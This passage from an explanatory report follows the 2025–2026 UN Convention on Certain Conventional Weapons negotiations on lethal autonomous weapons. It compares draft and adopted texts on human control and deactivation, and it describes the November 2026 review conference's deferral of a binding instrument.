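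The ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. An air-defence gun that can fire only at fast objects over an empty stretch of sea might meet that standard without a human veto. A drone hunting "militants" in a town would be much less likely to, because whoever launched it could not predict whom it would kill.

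The United States accepted part of Ireland's concern, that a long time might pass between a human judgment and the weapon's effects. It proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack. It also wanted to replace the clause on timely deactivation with wording based on the rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines, so that states would neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. This would deal with weapons left over after a battle but do little about the bus, because a munition diving at a rocket launcher is still serving its military purpose when the bus pulls up.

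Pakistan explained why these qualifications mattered so much by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a diligent commander has done her duty even if she used a weapon that nobody could stop. Requiring capacity would limit which weapons she could use. That would save lives when new facts emerge in time, but it would also rule out some useful weapons, including any that have to work where the enemy jams every communications link.

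### The text that states adopted

The day before adoption, the chair circulated a revised draft that many delegations called balanced. A United Nations transcript records complaints that the draft dropped a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Sri Lanka and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also objected to the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on the factors that should guide human control. Sri Lanka feared that states could excuse unmonitored attacks by saying monitoring was not feasible in intense fighting.

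The official date of adoption is 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The chair had announced that he would "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past midnight but officially end on the scheduled day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public.

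The table compares the drafts with the adopted text as Human Rights Watch and the chair described it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair's presentation of the adopted text to other delegates the following week. For the July draft, the table also uses the ICRC's paper and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September.

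| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation "and/or" a way to destroy or disable itself | Ability to deactivate or neutralise it | Neither account mentions it |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
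| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Not required in those words | Required | Removed |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States must refrain | States must refrain | Absent from the revised draft of 3 September |

Several states argued over the change in word order in the first row. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could include a machine controlling itself. Israel preferred the new order because "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon throughout.

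Human Rights Watch says the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas an earlier version referred to all international law. The chair described the final version as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway had earlier understood to include human rights law where that applies. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the chair mentions Ireland's phrase, and it is unclear from their accounts whether the final version kept any requirement to be able to stop the weapon. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

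### The review conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count uses a broader criterion, so it can't be compared directly with the 76.

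*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, supporters had retreated to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

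The parties agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, but put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also cites American opposition. Both accounts fit Løvold's, in which Russia held out on the last night after Russia and the United States had weakened the text during the week. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Turkey had also said in September that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

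The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did this in 1997, when they found Amended Protocol II too weak and negotiated a complete ban, the Ottawa Convention, outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise set strict rules that do not bind some of the states most likely to use the weapons.

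### Which questions the rules answer

| Text | Must someone look again? | When must the attack stop? | Who may stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Constant care, with no set time for a check | The target is not military or has special protection, or civilian harm would be excessive | Not specified |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No general duty | The weapon cannot attack as intended and gets no further input | The weapon or an operator |
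| Amended Protocol II | No | The mine reaches its time limit or no longer serves its purpose | The mine's own mechanism |
| December 2025 draft | No explicit duty | No specific trigger | An operator or the weapon's own mechanism |

The existing rules are clearest about when to reverse a decision. They give much less guidance on when to revisit one, and Norway's attempt to mention reassessment shows how little states agreed even on a modest duty. States agree that people remain responsible, but the rules generally let software call off an attack. The December draft would have made it hard to defend software that resumed an attack after an operator had cancelled it, because the weapon would be changing its mission without the operator.

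None of these rules requires anyone to go through with an attack. An operator who spares the rocket crew out of pity may be disobeying an order, but she has not broken the law of war, even if the rockets kill people the next day. The law therefore does not resolve MacIntosh's worry about squeamish officers who call off attacks that morality requires. Armed forces have to decide in their own orders how freely an operator may abort and whether she must give a reason.
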